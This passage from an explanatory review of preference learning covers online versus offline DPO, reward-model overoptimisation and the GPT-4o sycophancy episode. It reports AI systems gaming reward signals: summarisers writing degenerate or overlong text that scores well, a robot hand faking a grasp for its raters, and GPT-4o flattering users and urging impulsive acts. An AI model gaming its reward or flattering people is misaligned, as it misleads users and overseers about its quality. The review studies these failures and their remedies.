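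For their theorem, the researchers take the worst value of C among all models within a distance R of the best one. They measure both R and the remaining error, ε, by the difference in the weights that the models give to the features. In the worst case, offline training needs at least about

C/ε² comparisons

if the pairs come from the starting model. Online training needs about ln(R/ε) batches, each with about as many comparisons as the larger of

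C and R²/ε²

The 1/ε² term remains because individual judgements are noisy, and halving the error from noise takes four times as many comparisons. But this term no longer multiplies C, because only the first batch comes from the starting model.

The table shows what this means for R = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Offline training takes 10,000 times C comparisons. Online training takes about seven batches of at least a million comparisons each.

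| C | Offline comparisons | Online comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 7 million |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 7 million |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 700 million |

These figures illustrate how the requirements grow and are not estimates for a real model. If C were below about 700, the same formulas would show no saving from online training. So the theorem gives a reason to sample from the model only when the original responses have poor coverage.

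The proof assumes an exact judge, as well as the Bradley–Terry formula and known features. An exact judge draws each label from the true preference probabilities, so its labels can still be noisy. Swamy and colleagues used a fitted reward model, so this theorem cannot explain their result. With an imperfect judge, the language model would converge on that judge's preferences instead.

The theory doesn't require every response to come from the model being trained. Kim and colleagues also describe a method in which half the comparisons come from a fixed collection, chosen before training so that the responses vary in all the relevant features. Under similar assumptions, two rounds of this method are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. The method would be difficult to use in practice, because developers would need to know the features and work out a suitable mix of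 responses for every prompt.

### Results with fresh labels

Kim and colleagues also tested online training on summaries. A Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. The online version wrote and judged new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. The online model kept improving, but the offline model stopped improving early and then got worse.

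Both versions began with the trained model's own responses, so using those responses once was not enough. But the online version also received five times as many labelled pairs, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of labelling newer responses.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, again with a reward model as the judge. They tried ordinary DPO and a version with soft labels, loosely similar to DP3O. The table compares three online rounds with three passes over a fixed set of pairs.

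| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | General knowledge (MMLU) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 66.8 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO | 41.3 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 45.4 | 67.1 | 55.5 |
| Offline, soft labels | 36.5 | 67.0 | 56.3 |
| Online, soft labels | 44.0 | 67.1 | 56.1 |

Online DPO scored about four points higher than offline DPO on chat quality, no higher on general knowledge, and slightly lower on truthfulness. Soft labels did not make up for the lack of new responses in this comparison, since offline training with soft labels scored lower on chat than ordinary offline DPO, and moving it online added 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues got a better result with soft labels. Their method, DP3O, scored 19.3 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama model of the same size, compared with 18.2 for ordinary DPO. They took their soft labels from a reward model fitted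 to the training pairs, while Kim and colleagues used a ready-made one, so the value of soft labels may depend on the set-up.

### Separating new responses from new judgements

These studies do not separate two possible benefits of online training. It may find better responses using judgements that people have already made, or the judge may provide new information about the new responses. A clean test would give the same new responses to two judges.

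Researchers would start with a current large model, train it offline on a set of human comparisons, and fit a reward model to the same set. They would then sample pairs of new responses from the trained model and continue training four copies, with the same number of pairs and the same number of steps:

- The first copy learns from the reward model's labels on the new pairs.
- The second learns from fresh human labels on the same new pairs.
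- The third learns from fresh human labels on pairs written earlier by other models.
- The fourth takes another pass over the original comparisons.

The final evaluation should use human judges who supplied none of the training labels. If one copy beats another 53% of the time, about 2,200 head-to-head comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If the copy with reward-model labels did better than the one that reused the original comparisons, search would have helped without any new human information. If it also did as well as the copy with human labels on the same pairs, fresh judgements would have added little. If human labels on the new pairs led to better results than human labels on the old ones, that would show that the source of the responses matters even when the amount of new human data is equal.

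Scale could make fresh human labels on the model's own responses either less or more useful. A stronger model may already write excellent responses often enough for a reward model to find them easily. But its responses may also differ from those in older pairs in ways that a reward model fitted to those pairs cannot judge, and fresh labels would then be much more useful.

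## How far can a learned preference be pushed before people disagree with it?

A reward model learns from people's judgements of a limited set of responses, so its scores for very different responses are guesses. Training a language model to raise its score can move its responses away from the ones people judged, so heavier training relies more on guesses. Past some point, the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses stops improving or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

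Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asking labellers to compare the summaries with human references. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

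One heavily trained summariser diverged from its starting model by 250 nats, compared with 14 for the version chosen for final use. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so this is at least 5.2 nats per token. On a geometric average, the summariser therefore gave each token at least 180 times its starting probability. Its summary of a post by a tenant whose landlord hadn't repaired a broken fridge for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". Much the same phrases appear in its summaries of posts about a roommate, a job hunt and a gymnastics hobby. The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, but people wouldn't choose to read them.

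The learned score was still a better target for optimisation than ROUGE, a simple, standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When the researchers picked the best of n summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Why a high score selects for mistakes

Any method that looks for high scores will find responses that deserve them and responses that the reward model has overrated. Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response with score s then has

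expected quality = s × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)]

where V is the variance, which measures how much something differs between responses. If both variances are 1, half of any high score is error. The top-scoring response of 16 has an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. For the top response of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3.

Errors like these make the score too optimistic, but quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose instead that the reward model is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000, whose quality averages zero with a variance of 1. It gives the remaining response a score of 10, although its quality is −2.

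| Responses to choose from | Chance of choosing an overrated one | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | −2.00 |

Choosing from more responses helps until they are likely to include one that the reward model overrates. Rare responses seldom appear in the comparisons, so the reward model has little chance to learn that they are bad.

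Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar responses to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments. In their example, a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Geng and colleagues' model had the same kind of problem when it learned to prefer three headings to two and then wrote 81.

### Finding the turning point

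People would have to make a great many judgements to locate the peak, so Gao and colleagues used a model as the judge. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

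Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average score is set to zero, then

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The values of a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes counteract it.

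Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at

ln d = a/b − 1, where the gold score is b × d

The paper shows a and b only on graphs, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and b is 0.25 for both, best-of-n peaks at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, reached by choosing from about 150 responses. Reinforcement learning peaks at ln d = 1.4, or d = 4.1, where the KL divergence is 16 nats.

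| KL divergence in nats | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 100 | | 0.24 |

(Best-of-n would need about 24 million responses to reach 16 nats, and more than anyone could sample to reach 100.)

As in the example, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. A safe KL divergence for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

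The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a lower b, while the value of a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises the best gold score from 1.0 to 1.5. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The location of the peak in these experiments therefore depended mainly on the reward model.

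But the gold model is itself a reward model, and people may disagree with it. One test question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Its top choice among 30,000 called a pothole a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored that response higher, at 0.55, though most people would surely prefer the sponge.

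### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit comparisons, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human references.

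With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak constraint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO. Unlike DPO, IPO sets a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and its loss rises if the gap exceeds the target.

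Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. Each win rate came from only 256 posts and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the data support a hump but don't determine its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how loosely these losses constrain the probability of responses outside the pairs. If one judge prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C, the DPO loss can be at its minimum whether C gets almost none of the probability or almost all of it.

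For models of the same size, the usual training statistics (loss and accuracy on preference pairs) were poor predictors of summary quality. Developers who watch only those figures could easily train past the point where quality peaks.

### How much more data helps

The models in these experiments are now old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter judge based on Llama 3.3. They trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and used the reward models either to pick the best response or to reweight the whole set.

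Each reward model had a peak gold score, after which further selection stopped helping. This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each improvement needed far more data than the last. If the pattern continued, repeating the gain from raising M from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm, which fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, implies 150 million, still far more than people could label.

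The researchers also derive an upper limit of this shape. The derivation assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the qualities of different responses are independent, so judging one reveals nothing about another. Real reward models do generalise between responses, and the researchers found that real scores were not quite normally distributed. The experiment therefore supports the pattern better than the derivation does, but it involved no human judges and no training of the language model.

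Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### Long answers

Optimisation can exploit small errors in a reward model, such as a bias towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A summariser trained against that reward model can raise its score by adding words that readers don't need.

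Gao and colleagues report that optimised models in other experiments wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* similarly warns of wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. The decline makes sense if length is only one of many features that training can exaggerate.

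### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users, but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

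The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to a single response, so the episode is not direct evidence about preference pairs. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and three changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering one. Any single change leaves the honest answer 0.3 points ahead, but all three together put it 0.1 points behind. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, one change leaves the flattering answer with a probability of 0.2%, while three give it 88%. (These numbers are invented, since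 OpenAI has not published its reward weights.)

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users.

### Were the judgements mispredicted or mistaken?

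The strange summaries resulted from the reward model's failure to predict labellers' choices. Labellers disliked these summaries, so an accurate reward model would have given them low scores.

The GPT-4o update looks more like a failure of the judgements themselves. Users may have liked being agreed with in the moment, in which case predicting their ratings more accurately would have rewarded flattery just as much. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this reading because it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI has not shown how well its reward signal predicted users' ratings, so prediction errors may also have contributed.

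The same failure can occur with pairs. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human comparisons to look as if it was grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers similarly rewarded copying. Gold-model experiments cannot detect this problem because they define the gold model's judgements as correct.

The summaries were probably too long both because the reward model undervalued shorter ones that people preferred and because labellers seem to have liked longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the larger preference-trained model's advantage over imitation training.

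To find out why people disagree with a learned preference, developers could show heavily optimised responses to the people who made the original judgements. If those people dislike the responses, the reward model has mispredicted their judgements. If they approve but better-informed judges object, the problem lies in the original judgements, and collecting more of the same kind won't help.

### What the remedies achieve

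A KL penalty can stop a model from going too far, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same, and the penalty had much the same effect as ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty is therefore useful only if developers know roughly where the gold score peaks. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that doubling the data allows about 0.7 nats more. This rule adjusts an existing limit, but developers would still need human judgements to set the initial one.

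Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, since people judge the unfamiliar responses that the model has begun to write. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit of retraining the reward model in each of k rounds. If each round covers a distance of d/k and has the same a and b, the total is

gold score = k × (d/k) × [a − b ln(d/k)] = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With the illustrative values for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.1 from 1.0 to 2.4. But the formula implies that the highest achievable score grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which cannot continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

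Kim and colleagues' online summariser gives some support, since it kept improving with newly judged responses. However, its judge was a model, and it had more labels than the offline version.

Using several reward models can help if their errors differ. In the earlier example with equal variances, half of a high score was error. Averaging four reward models with independent errors would reduce the error to a fifth of the score. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for models trained on the same comparisons, 38% of the score would be error. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models reduced overoptimisation. In one of those studies, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also can't correct a preference for flattery that all the judges share.

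Fixing this requires better judgements. Stiennon and colleagues proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate responses quickly and accurately, but left this to future work. They also supervised their labellers more closely than Ziegler and colleagues had, which may have helped, though their models were larger too. The GPT-4o episode provides a little more evidence, because some expert testers noticed a problem that did not show up in the user tests. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like theirs even when the user tests look good.
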